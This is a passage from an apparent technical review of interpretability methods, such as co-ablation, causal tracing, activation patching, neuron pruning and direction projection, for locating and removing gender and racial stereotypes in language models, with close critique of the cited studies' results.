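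The ranking depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage caused, size of the change in the output, and depth in the network. Using these sets in place of the name movers gave an AUC of only about 0.40. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered their AUC to 0.74. The strongest name mover alone gave 0.94, so any one of them would probably have been a good starting point.

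Layer normalisation's rescaling does not explain the result either. Holding the normalisation scale fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, because this reduced the apparent growth of unrelated heads more than that of the backup heads.

The backups' response was also gradual, with no sign of a threshold. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in four equal steps, the average damage from removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Removing the whole primary set at once also helps reveal redundancy. In Gemma and Qwen, Ahmad and colleagues found that altering both core neurons changed later neurons more than altering either one alone.

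### Tests on other models

Only GPT-2 Small has a documented list of backup heads, so tests in other models have to be indirect. Gong and colleagues tested eight such models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they took four induction heads as the primary set, added the ten highest-scoring other heads, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting a repeated sequence of tokens when heads were removed. Removing the ten added heads did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing ten random heads.

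This shows that the method finds important heads, but it doesn't show that those heads are backups, since removing any important heads would also do damage. Ranking heads by their effect in the intact model did better in three of the eight models. Conditional co-ablation was the best of the six methods in only four models, and a gradient-based score from the intact model had a slightly higher average.

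A more specific test in GPT-2 Small compared the scores with how much each head actually repaired, using four kinds of primary set and three prompt formats for each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. The evidence for conditional co-ablation is therefore strong for one circuit but modest elsewhere.

The method could test D'Souza's explanation directly. The 400 zeroed neurons would be the primary set, and removing any component that holds another copy of the stereotype should have a larger effect once those neurons are zeroed. But if they were never part of the mechanism, the ranking would probably be as uninformative as those from the mismatched sets.

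### Searching for sets that affect gender bias

Multi-component causal tracing searches for the set of components, of a given size, whose joint replacement changes the output most. It does not need a known circuit. The method developed from the work of Vig and colleagues, who measured how single heads and neurons affected gender bias in GPT-2 and built sets from them in two ways. Top-k selection measures each component alone and takes the k strongest. Greedy selection repeatedly adds the component that most increases the set's joint effect.

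Top-k selection and greedy selection can both overlook spare copies. Top-k selection ranks them at the bottom, and greedy selection skips them because adding the first one brings no gain. Greedy selection is also slow, since choosing 40% of the 384 heads in GPT-2 Medium takes about 47,000 joint replacements, each tested on the whole dataset.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replace the choice between including and excluding a component with a soft mask mᵢ between 0 and 1. The component's value becomes

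(1 − mᵢ) × its current value + mᵢ × its value on a contrasting sentence.

If the two values are 4 and 0, a mask of 0.25 gives 3. Gradient descent then adjusts all masks together to minimise

1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ),

where ℓ is the proportional change in the ratio between the anti-stereotypical and stereotypical continuations. This is the measure Vig and colleagues used. The first term shrinks as the effect grows. The λ₁ term penalises large sets, and the λ₂ term penalises masks near 0.5, which would change most when rounded to 0 or 1.

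Together, the penalties push a mask towards 1 if it is above ½(1 + λ₁/λ₂) and towards 0 if it is below. For example, the threshold is 0.55 when λ₁ is a tenth of λ₂. All masks start at 0.5, and the penalties increase during the search to keep it from settling on a set too early. The search ends once the number of masks above 0.5 is no larger than the target.

Starting at 0.5 should help reveal spare copies, because each component is evaluated while the others are already half replaced. Yan and colleagues did not test this on a circuit with known backups.

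For attention heads, they replaced the attention weights on sentences from the WinoBias and WinoGender datasets. One sentence begins "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she", and the measure compares continuations that link the pronoun to one person or the other. For MLPs, they replaced individual entries of the MLP outputs, the units D'Souza called neurons, on sentences such as "The nurse said that". The table gives some of the values of ℓ.

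| Model | Components replaced | Top-k | Greedy | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 20% of heads, WinoBias | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 20% of heads, WinoBias | 0.378 | 0.406 | 0.394 |
| GPT-2 XL | 20% of heads, WinoBias | 0.531 | too slow | 0.563 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20% of heads, WinoBias | 0.358 | too slow | 1.007 |
| GPT-2 Small | up to 10% of MLP neurons | 127 | too slow | 1,320 |
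| GPT-2 Medium | up to 2.5% of MLP neurons | 62 | too slow | 1,312 |

For heads in GPT-2 models, the soft mask improved on top-k selection by only about 1% to 14%, and greedy selection, where feasible, did slightly better than the soft mask. If spare copies had hidden the importance of many heads, the gap should have been wider. This result concerns only where the heads attend, so copies in the MLPs or in the information the heads move could have gone unnoticed.

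In Llama 3.2 1B, the soft mask more than doubled the top-k score in five of eight settings. On WinoGender, top-k selection scored higher than the soft mask with 10% of heads (0.450 against 0.366), but with 40% its score fell to 0.366 while the soft mask reached 2.449. Heads that looked useful alone evidently interfered with each other when combined. The soft mask's gains were small in Qwen3 1.7B, as in GPT-2, so model age alone does not explain the difference.

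The huge values for MLP neurons need careful reading because ℓ is based on a ratio. Two components that each double the ratio have ℓ = 1 separately. If their effects on the logits add, together they quadruple the ratio, so ℓ = 3. The interaction appears to be +1, even though the components don't interact. For the same reason, steady growth in logits looks like exponential growth in ℓ. Neither pattern is enough to show nonlinear effects, though Yan and colleagues present both as evidence of them.

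The gap for GPT-2 Small is much smaller on a logarithmic scale, where an ℓ of 1,320 corresponds to an increase of 7.2 in the log of the average ratio and an ℓ of 127 to an increase of 4.9. The remaining gap still suggests that the search found combinations that the single effects did not predict. But in the nurse example, changing the word to "man" multiplied the ratio by only about 94. Sets that multiply it by more than a thousand can force a pronoun, but they may not be what normally determines it.

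### Fitting the same model repeatedly

A search that returns one set may have chosen arbitrarily between copies. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, offer a way to detect this. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and fit the gates to make correct answers more likely. Starting from those values, they fit the gates twice more, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0. A head whose gate stays open in both fits helps with the task, and one whose gate stays closed in both interferes with it. If the gate follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant in that fit.

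When two copies of a component are redundant, either gate can close as long as the other stays open, and which one closes may depend on chance. Nam and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. On syntax questions, 1.2% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B helped in every run, but 72.1% helped in at least one. On mathematical problems, the figures were 38.3% and 81.1%.

One would expect this if many heads can substitute for one another, at least in the syntax task. Some of the spread may be noise, because a head is counted even if it passes the threshold in only one of ten runs. Removing the heads that alternate between runs, separately and then together, would be a more direct test.

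### The two directions of a patch

One can also detect redundancy by patching the same component in both directions. Let N be the drop in the output when the component gets its value from the contrasting input, and P the gain when its original value is put into the contrasting run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

N − P = INT,

where INT measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the original or the contrasting input.

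Suppose the output is 2 on the original input and 0 on the contrasting one. If the component and the rest of the model each carry a copy that is sufficient on its own, N is 0, P is 2 and INT is −2. If both are needed, N is 2, P is 0 and INT is +2. In GPT-2 Small, INT is negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for head 8.6, which helps direct the name movers' attention. INT is also negative for the backup name movers, which explains why they look unimportant when patched in the usual direction.

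Chen and colleagues use the two directions to sort the connections in a circuit. Connections found only by copying contrasting values into the original run belong to AND gates, those found only by the reverse procedure belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. If one search is stricter than the other, some ADDER connections are misclassified.

This test takes only two patched runs per component. It does not identify the other copies, so it complements conditional co-ablation.

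Vig and colleagues found that the two directions gave similar results for attention heads, and assumed that such interactions were negligible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the similarity to the inputs, which differed only in whether they used "she" or "he". They prove that INT is at most the product of three quantities: how much the component changes between the inputs, how much the rest of the signal changes, and the maximum curvature of the function that turns both into an output. The first two are small when the inputs are similar.

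The two patching directions gave quite different rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads for gender bias, with a rank correlation of 0.603, compared with 0.996 for subject–verb agreement. The gender-bias rankings may differ because most heads have effects near zero, so tiny interactions can change their order. Whatever the cause, a list of the most important heads for gender bias depends partly on the direction of the patch.

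### Why patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can give different answers about the same component even when nothing interacts. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a model that chooses option A if a score s is positive and option B if it is negative. Several carriers add to the score. If a carrier contributes c_A on one input and c_B on another, then on the second input

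- patching in its value from the first input changes s by c_A − c_B
- deleting it changes s by −c_B.

Patching measures the carrier's contrast between the inputs, while ablation measures its absolute level on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other.

Suppose three carriers each contribute 1 to the score on the first input and −0.5 on the second, and a constant adds 0.5. The scores are then 3.5 and −1. On the second input, patching in any one carrier's value from the first raises the score to 0.5 and changes the choice from B to A. Deleting any one carrier raises the score only to −0.5, so the choice stays B. A researcher would conclude from patching that every carrier is sufficient, but from ablation that every carrier is dispensable. The choice is redundantly encoded, even though the score is a plain sum with no interaction or self-repair. Conversely, a carrier that contributes 5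 on both inputs has no effect when patched, but deleting it lowers the score by 5.

Khemais found that patching and deletion gave conflicting results in a small transformer trained to look up values under two question formats. Patching the output of one MLP layer changed the answer in 85% of cases, but deleting the corresponding directions from its weights still left 57% of answers correct in the affected format.

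A complete deletion can also produce a systematic error, which Khemais calls conditional collapse. Suppose the scores on two inputs are 3 and −1, and the carriers contribute 2 and −2. Without the carriers, both scores are 1, so the model chooses A on both inputs and is always wrong on the second. Both scores move to their original average whenever the carriers' contributions cancel across the pair and nothing else distinguishes the inputs. Similarly, deleting everything that separates "nurse" from "plumber" would leave a model with the same pronoun preference for both, and that preference might not be neutral.

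These exact conditions rarely hold in trained networks. A looser version guaranteed a collapse for only 10% of the tested combinations of input pairs and deletions, although a collapse occurred in 44.5%. In one network, deleting a single head produced one systematic error on 93% of the relevant inputs. Deleting both that head and the MLP in its layer largely removed this error and produced the opposite one on 97.7% of inputs in the other format. This could not happen in a simple sum if both deletions met the exact conditions. The larger deletion clearly did not meet them, and the MLP's response to the missing head may have contributed.

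Khemais's simple model omits such interactions. A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), measured them between a head and an MLP in a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the three circuits that contained both components, the relative size of the interaction ranged from 0.066 to 0.327. Adding up the effects of separate ablations would therefore have approximated the joint effect well in one circuit and poorly in another.

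## Removing a chosen group of heads or neurons

If many components contribute to a stereotype, removing enough of them together should weaken it. Several studies report that it does, with groups ranging from three attention heads to tens of thousands of neurons. But D'Souza zeroed 400 neurons and saw almost no change. The outcome depends on how researchers choose the group, which benchmark they use and what else the chosen components do.

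### Estimating effects with gradients

A large model has too many neurons to patch one by one, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. Attribution patching does this for all components at once:

effect ≈ g · (a′ − a)

Here a is a component's value on the current input, a′ is its value on a contrasting input, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes with a. If a neuron goes from 1 to 3 and each unit of increase adds 0.2 to the output measure, the estimated effect is 0.4. One run on each input and one backward pass give the estimates for every component.

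This estimate assumes that the output changes linearly. Integrated gradients reduce the error when it does not. The method scales a neuron from zero up to its normal value in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the neuron's value. For one neuron, with all others free to respond, the result approximates how much the output would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero, so it misses spare copies for the same reason that a single ablation does.

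### Where a stereotype is readable and where it has influence

Another way to choose components is to start from the layers where a probe works best. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) compared probes with attribution patching in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the grandson struggles with the app. The model is asked who was not comfortable using the phone, and the stereotyped answer is the grandfather.

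The probe was a classifier trained on each layer's residual stream, averaged over all positions, to tell whether the correct or the stereotyped answer had been appended to the text. It did best in the middle layers, around layer 15 of 32 in Llama and layers 21 to 23 in Gemma and Qwen. Attribution patching of the residual stream gave the highest values at the final layer in all three models. The two peaks were 53% of the model's depth apart in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

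Much of this gap comes from measuring the residual stream, which accumulates the output of every layer so far. After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position alone. Replacing that vector with the one from another input therefore reproduces the other input's prediction exactly, whether the question concerns stereotypes or capital cities. In earlier layers, some of the relevant information is still at other positions, so replacing the last position recovers less of the difference between the two predictions.

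If the patch covered every position, an exact replacement would recover the full difference at every layer, so the profile would be flat. A rise towards the output would then come from the linear estimate, which becomes more accurate as fewer nonlinear steps remain. Patching each layer's contribution instead of the running total would show more clearly which layers matter.

The layer where attribution first becomes detectable is more informative than the layer where it peaks. Attribution was first detectable at layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in the other two models, in each case before the probe peaked. So the results do not show that a stereotype becomes readable before it influences the output, and Tumurchuluun and colleagues note that their percentages compare only peaks. The probe also has the same timing problem as D'Souza's, because it works on text that already contains an answer,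 while attribution patching concerns an answer the model has yet to give.

### Removing one stereotype feature at a time

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active on a stereotyped answer than on the alternative. They removed these features from the residual stream one at a time and measured the change in bias on SHADES, a separate multilingual set of stereotypes. The table gives the results for four sets of autoencoders, two of them trained on Llama.

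| Autoencoders | Features removed | Mean change in bias | Removals that lowered bias | Significant reductions | Language-agnostic features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 535 | −0.055 | 62.5% | 9.6% | 18% |
| Gemma-Scope | 744 | −0.016 | 58.1% | 3.1% | 6% |
| Qwen-Multi | 702 | −0.0008 | 50.6% | 4.3% | 6% |
| Llama-Multi | 499 | +0.0002 | 43.4% | 1.8% | 7% |

Removing a feature could lower or raise bias. For stereotypes about disability, removals raised bias by 0.280 on average with Llama-Scope but lowered it by 0.090 with Gemma-Scope. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce significant reductions in about 2.5% of cases, so only Llama-Scope clearly differs from chance. Part of its effect may also come from the autoencoder's reconstruction error, because the intervention replaces the model's activation with an imperfect reconstruction. Unless the baseline run uses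 the same reconstruction, this error is included in every feature's measured effect.

The last column counts features whose effect was similar across languages, meaning that the effect's standard deviation was less than half its mean absolute size. By the same rule, no feature in any set had a similar effect across categories such as age and disability. Tumurchuluun and colleagues infer that stable effects are more common across languages than across categories.

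That contrast is weaker than it looks, because SHADES covers only three of the four languages. Suppose a feature had no real effect and its results in three languages were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The rule would still count it as language-agnostic in 7 to 11% of cases, depending on how one computes the standard deviation. With six categories, fewer than 1% of such features would pass. Noise alone could therefore produce the 6 to 7% in three of the four sets, but Llama-Scope's 18% is harder to explain that way.

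Tumurchuluun and colleagues also note that their ablations do not account for redundancy.

### Groups of attention heads in BERT and T5

Some of the earlier reports of success concern attention heads. Ma, Scheible and colleagues, whose ranking method D'Souza adapted, studied BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes each of T5 and Flan-T5. They ranked heads by how much each helped a classifier detect stereotypes, then removed the top-ranked heads and measured each model's own preferences on StereoSet.

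In T5-base, removing 62 heads moved the stereotype score to within 0.11 points of the ideal 50. The combined score rose by 3.09 points, and the language modelling score also improved. In Flan-T5-base, the best result without a loss in language modelling came from removing 11 heads. Removing 131 heads gave a higher combined score, because the fall in the stereotype score outweighed the loss of language ability. The combined score can therefore rise when a model is damaged, since choosing more randomly also moves its stereotype score towards 50. Reporting the group size that scored best also makes the results look better than a size fixed in advance would.

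The side effects varied by task. After fine-tuning, the pruned BERT scored higher than the full model at judging whether sentences were grammatical (59.89 against 56.60). The largest drop was in RoBERTa's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, which fell from 72.56% to 67.15% on a small dataset.

Rankings transferred only partly between datasets and between models. Within the same model, rankings from different stereotype datasets had correlations of 0.10 to 0.42. Using BERT's ranking to prune RoBERTa, or the reverse, improved the combined score at some group sizes, but less consistently than using a model's own ranking.

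In *Bias A-head?*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025) used a gradient to choose heads. They multiplied each head's output by a switch set to 1 and calculated how slightly lowering the switch would change a bias measure called SEAT. SEAT tests, for example, whether the model's final-layer vectors for words such as "emotional" are closer to those for female words than to those for male words. In BERT-base, 45 of the 144 heads increased gender bias by this estimate. The table shows the results of removing heads entirely. Pseudo-perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts each word from the rest of the text.

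| Heads removed | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| Three with the highest bias scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| Three with the most negative scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| Three at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Removing three heads lowered the SEAT score by about 10% with almost no harm to language modelling. Removing the other 42 as well did not lower the score further, and it harmed language modelling about as much as removing 45 random heads. A gradient computed on the intact model describes the effect of small changes, so it poorly predicts the effect of deleting a third of all heads.

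Yang and colleagues used SEAT both to select the heads and to test the effect of removing them, but SEAT measures associations in the model's internal vectors, not in its output. They therefore also compared the probabilities BERT gives to "she" and "he" for filling a blank in a sentence, adjusted for how likely each pronoun is in general. Removing the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the bias for mathematics and arts from 1.23 to 0.86, left the bias for career and family at 1.39, and slightly raised the bias for science and arts, from 0.97 to 0.99. Removing all 45 raised the career and family bias to 1.57. The heads therefore affect some gender associations in BERT's output, but not all. Yang and colleagues also scored heads in GPT-2 and Llama 2, but report removals only for BERT.

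### A few neurons for each type of bias

With neurons, the groups can be much smaller relative to the model. In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) rewrote stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs as sentences in which BERT had to fill in the social group. In one, BERT had to name a group that often faces accusations of lacking work ethic, and the expected answer was "young people". They then used integrated gradients to identify an average of roughly 13 to 20 MLP neurons for each of nine types of bias.

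Zeroing these neurons lowered BERT's confidence in the expected group, but it did so on control prompts too. In the uncased base model, the average increase in perplexity was 2.34 for the targeted bias and 2.03 for the controls, compared with 1.93 and 1.30 in the cased version. The controls were also stereotypes, drawn from the other types of bias, so the experiment does not compare stereotypes with ordinary language.

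These numbers are more likely to be proportional increases in perplexity than ratios of perplexity after the removal to perplexity before, although Voria and colleagues treat them as ratios when they describe rises of 70 to 130%. If they were ratios, one fine-tuned version's average of 0.97 would mean that perplexity fell in some comparisons, but the reported test statistic implies that it rose in all 81. Read as proportional increases, the numbers for the uncased base model would mean that perplexity rose by 234% on the targeted bias and 203% on the controls, which suggests that few of the removed neurons are specific to one type of bias.

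As in D'Souza's first experiment, the measure covers only how likely the stereotyped answer is. If the neurons helped BERT name social groups in general, zeroing them would make every group less likely, including "young people."

The effect on other tasks depended on fine-tuning. Without it, BERT-large lost 0.46 in accuracy on sentiment and 0.40 on detecting a disrespectful tone, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. The accuracy of versions fine-tuned for these tasks did not change. Voria and colleagues summarise the changes as staying within 2 to 3%, but the losses without fine-tuning were much larger.

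### Pruning racial bias out of price advice

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, tested transfer between contexts more systematically. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct what initial offer to make for a car, a piano or another product, and varied only the seller's name. The model suggested lower offers to sellers whose names people associate with Black Americans. The gap averaged 0.59 standard deviations across the ten products where it was largest.

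They scored each neuron by its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights, once for Black-associated names and once for white-associated names. They then zeroed the neurons that ranked in the top 40% for Black-associated names but not in the top 35% for white-associated names. This removes at least 5% of the scored neurons, or tens of thousands in a model of this size. They scored attention heads by the attention from later words to the name, and removed the 40 highest-scoring heads for Black-associated names, except any that were among the 5 highest-scoring for white-associated names. This removes 35 to 40 of the model's 1,024 heads.

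The table gives the gap that remains after removing a group chosen using either the same prompt or other prompts. A negative number means lower offers for Black-associated names.

| Prompts used to choose the group | Gap after removing neurons | Gap after removing heads |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The other nine products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
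| Nine prompts about services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Removing neurons chosen for the same product closed the gap and slightly reversed it. Removing neurons chosen from other kinds of questions closed only 37% of it, and removing heads chosen that way closed almost none. Ma, Salinas and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context.

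But the size of the group changed along with the context. For the last two rows, the researchers included only components that were selected for all nine prompts, and they note that the last row involved the fewest alterations. The weaker effect could therefore come from removing fewer components rather than from the change in context. Removing groups of the same size in every condition would separate the two explanations.

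They also found that 12 to 16% of the neurons chosen for another kind of question were in the group for a given product. Each group contained at least 5% of all scored neurons, so chance alone would give an overlap of at least 5%. The contexts therefore share more neurons than chance predicts, though most of the chosen neurons differ.

Pruning appears to have done little damage, but the test was narrow. At least 98% of answers after pruning were still numbers within the range of the intact model's answers. This shows that the model could still suggest a plausible price, but it doesn't show that its other abilities were intact.

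### Stereotypes and factual gender in the same neurons

A model needs gender information even if it has no stereotypes. "She" follows from the meaning of "woman" after "The woman is nice, isn't", but after "The nurse is nice, isn't" it is a reasonable guess only because of a stereotype about nurses. Veloso and Schütze built the GKnow benchmark to test both kinds of prompt. Some prompts call for a pronoun and others for a word such as "female". They used 6,992 of its 91,490 examples.

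Earlier reports had presented neuron removal as a way to reduce bias. Liu and colleagues (2024), for example, also chose neurons with a method based on integrated gradients, set them to zero and evaluated the result on StereoSet. Veloso and Schütze selected neurons that raised the probability of the stereotyped answer when the model had to name a gender, and zeroed the top 10 or 50. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B as each answer's percentage share of the combined probability of three options, averaged over the prompts.

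| Prompts and answer | Intact | 10 neurons zeroed | 50 neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical: stereotyped gender | 67.66 | 63.59 | 47.03 |
| Stereotypical: opposite gender | 28.90 | 26.38 | 23.81 |
| Stereotypical: neutral word | 3.43 | 10.03 | 29.16 |
| Factual: correct gender | 91.49 | 90.12 | 79.86 |
| Factual: opposite gender | 7.17 | 7.92 | 12.38 |
| Factual: neutral word | 1.33 | 1.96 | 7.77 |
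| StereoSet: stereotype | 65.26 | 64.06 | 62.60 |
| StereoSet: anti-stereotype | 26.27 | 26.68 | 27.60 |

Zeroing 50 neurons cut the stereotyped answer's probability by more than 20 points, all of which went to neutral words such as "they" and "person". With neutral words excluded, the stereotyped gender's share of the remaining probability fell only from 70% to 66%. On factual prompts, the correct gender's share, calculated the same way, fell from 93% to 87%. The removal mostly made gendered words less likely. It had a smaller effect on the choice between genders, and that effect weakened factual knowledge more than the stereotype.

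A second benchmark, DiFair, shows the same lack of selectivity. It measures the gap between the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine word. Zeroing the 50 neurons reduced this gap by about two thirds both in sentences that give no clue to gender (from 6.48 to 2.23) and in sentences that do (from 45.57 to 15.30).

In Olmo 7B, the other model in the study, more of the lost probability went to the opposite gender. Zeroing 50 neurons lowered the stereotyped answer's share from 63.66 to 56.26 and raised the opposite gender's from 26.62 to 31.11. The correct answer's share on factual prompts fell by almost as much, from 90.07 to 82.80.

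The damage extended to grammar. Veloso and Schütze gave Olmo prompts that call for a pronoun after a stereotyped subject, and counted the parts of speech among its ten most likely next words. Zeroing just five neurons reduced the number of personal pronouns from 308 to 130 and increased the number of base-form verbs from 232 to 344.

### Overlapping circuits

To see why a removal affects both kinds of gender information, Veloso and Schütze looked for the circuit behind each task. They scored the connections between heads and MLPs using attribution patching with integrated gradients, then kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

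In Llama, the circuit for choosing a pronoun after a stereotyped subject overlapped with the circuit for choosing one after a noun such as "sister". Of the components in either circuit, 66% were in both, and of the connections in either, 46% were in both. When the task was to name the gender, these figures were 84% and 42%.

The circuits varied more with the kind of word the model had to produce than with whether the prompt involved a stereotype. The stereotype circuit for pronouns shared 11% of its connections with the stereotype circuit for naming a gender. Similarly, among the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each task, the stereotyped and factual pronoun tasks shared 70, while the two stereotype tasks shared 9.

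A likely reason is that the selection method favours neurons close to the output. A neuron that makes "she" more likely is useful after both "nurse" and "woman", so it scores highly on both. Many of the shared neurons that Veloso and Schütze could interpret directly raise or lower the probability of pronouns, and all the examples they list are in layers 23 to 31 of 32. But their interpretation method works best in late layers, so this evidence is only suggestive. Earlier components that link nurses with women might be more specific, but the selection method could miss them if they are redundant.

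Veloso and Schütze also ran each circuit on the other tasks. The circuit for naming a gender from a stereotyped subject fully recovered Llama's behaviour when the subject was a pronoun, but the pronoun circuit recovered only 42% of the behaviour on stereotyped subjects. The two circuits share only 8% of their connections, which could still allow full recovery if the stereotype circuit is much larger and contains the connections needed for the pronoun task. Stereotyped prompts may therefore use the connections for factual gender plus additional ones, though a larger circuit would tend to do well on any related task.

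### Why the results conflict

Group size alone does not explain why Veloso and Schütze found a large effect and D'Souza did not. Their 50 neurons were about 0.01% of the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, while D'Souza's 400 were about 4% of the head outputs in GPT-2 Small.

How the neurons are chosen matters more. D'Souza chose neurons that helped a probe recognise a stereotype in finished text, whereas Veloso and Schütze chose neurons that affected the probability of the answer. Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed the stereotyped answer's share by 0.02 points. Zeroing up to 50 neurons that ranked among the top scorers for the stereotype task but for no other task raised it slightly, from 67.67 to 67.96. Perhaps no important neuron is specific to stereotypes. But excluding the neurons shared between tasks also excludes many of the strongest ones, so those that remain could be too weak to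 matter or be duplicated elsewhere in the network.

The choice of benchmark explains another part of the conflict. The 50 neurons that had a large effect on GKnow had no significant effect on StereoSet. Veloso and Schütze chose the neurons on prompts whose answer is a gender, such as "female". The answers in StereoSet are words such as "soft" or "determined", which other neurons may promote. They also tested only the 104 StereoSet gender items in which the blank comes last, too few to detect a small effect reliably. Gender stereotypes may therefore have changed despite the null result on StereoSet, and the model may still have other stereotypes about women despite the large effect on GKnow.

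Part of Llama's large effect also came from using zero as the replacement value. When Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons to their average values instead, the stereotyped answer's share fell by 6.1 points and the factual answer's by 3.3. In Olmo, average values did far more harm than zeros. The factual answer's share fell from 90.07 to 57.53, and the stereotyped answer's share on StereoSet fell from 65.55 to 47.99. Much of the StereoSet drop was offset by a rise in the unrelated word's share, from 7.82 to 20.51. On a benchmark with no factual prompts, someone who looked only at the stereotyped answer could mistake this damage for a reduction in bias.

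A large group effect can come from redundancy or from many small contributions that add up, and comparing the two group sizes gives only weak evidence of which applies here. In Llama, zeroing the top ten neurons lowered the stereotyped share by 4.1 points, and the next 40 lowered it at about the same rate, roughly 0.4 points per neuron. Lower-ranked neurons should matter less, so this steady rate may mean that removing the first ten made the others more important. In Olmo, zeroing the top ten lowered the share by 7.37 points, and zeroing the next 40 as well lowered it by only another 0.03.

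## Removing or changing a concept across all its carriers

To remove a concept by deleting heads or neurons, a researcher first has to find the components that carry it. The alternative is to remove the concept's direction from the residual stream, regardless of which components wrote it there. This also removes spare copies that nobody has found, if they use the same direction.

### Projecting out a direction

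For a direction v of length 1, the strength of the concept in the residual stream x is x · v. Setting this strength to zero gives the projection

x′ = x − (x · v)v.

Because v · v = 1, nothing is left along v:

x′ · v = x · v − (x · v)(v · v) = 0.

Everything in x at a right angle to v stays the same.

In the earlier four-dimensional example, an embedding, an attention head and an MLP all wrote along v = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) at the position of "nurse". The table shows what the projection does to each contribution.

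| Writer | Contribution | Strength along v | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | (2, 0, 1, 1) |
| Attention head | (1, 2, −1, 0) | 2 | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| MLP | (0, 2, 0, −2) | 2 | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Sum (the stream) | (4, 5, −1, −2) | 6 | (1, 2, 2, 1) |

The strengths along v add, so subtracting 6v from the stream removes all three contributions at once. The later head that depended on this signal still gave "nurse" a weight of 0.95 with only one writer left, but gives it 0.05 after the projection. Deleting all three writers would have the same effect on that head, but would also remove everything else they wrote.

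The projection acts only at one layer and one position. If an earlier head has already copied the gender information from "nurse" to a later word, that copy remains. Later layers can also write the concept back. Suppose a later neuron responds to the direction u = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Because u is at a right angle to v, the projection leaves the strength along u at 3. If the neuron then adds 3v, the stream becomes (2.5, 3.5, 0.5, −0.5), its strength along v is 3 again, and the attention weight on "nurse" returns to 1.00.

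After a single projection removes a concept's direction v from the residual stream, the model can write the concept back along v whenever something else in the stream predicts it, and the identity of the word "nurse" is usually enough. Repeating the projection after every layer prevents this. So does multiplying every matrix and bias vector that writes to the stream by I − vvᵀ, which stops all components from writing along v.

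### Removing a unit and removing its direction

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) compared the two kinds of removal in a purpose-built 125-million-parameter language model. A quarter of each MLP's capacity goes to units that compute "A and B" or "A and not B" from two inputs, which makes a few of them readable without further analysis. One unit in the first layer separates frequent function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo".

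Removing this unit's output changed the model's next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms). But projecting the axis between function and content words out of the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as projecting out a random direction. For an axis that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

Oskin concludes that training spreads each feature over many units, so researchers should ablate directions. But the results for units and directions are on different scales. For directions, Oskin gives only ratios to the effect of removing a random direction, and one random direction out of 768 may matter very little. If removing it raised the loss by 0.00001 nats, 148 times that would still be only about 0.0015. The comparison also can't distinguish redundant from distributed encoding, because removing a direction would have a larger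 effect than removing a unit even if each unit added a small share of the feature.

Removing the logical units of whole layers gives better evidence of redundancy. Removing them from all 12 layers together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time added up to about 3.5 nats. These results may not carry over to stereotypes, because the features are grammatical and the results come from a single training run.

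### Bias that survives the removal of a direction

Erasing a direction removes a concept only if that direction holds all of it. Early evidence that it may not came from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction from ten word pairs such as "he" and "she" and projected it out of all words that are not gendered by definition. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as measured before the projection, and used a clustering algorithm to divide them into two groups. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words after the projection, compared with 99.9% before.

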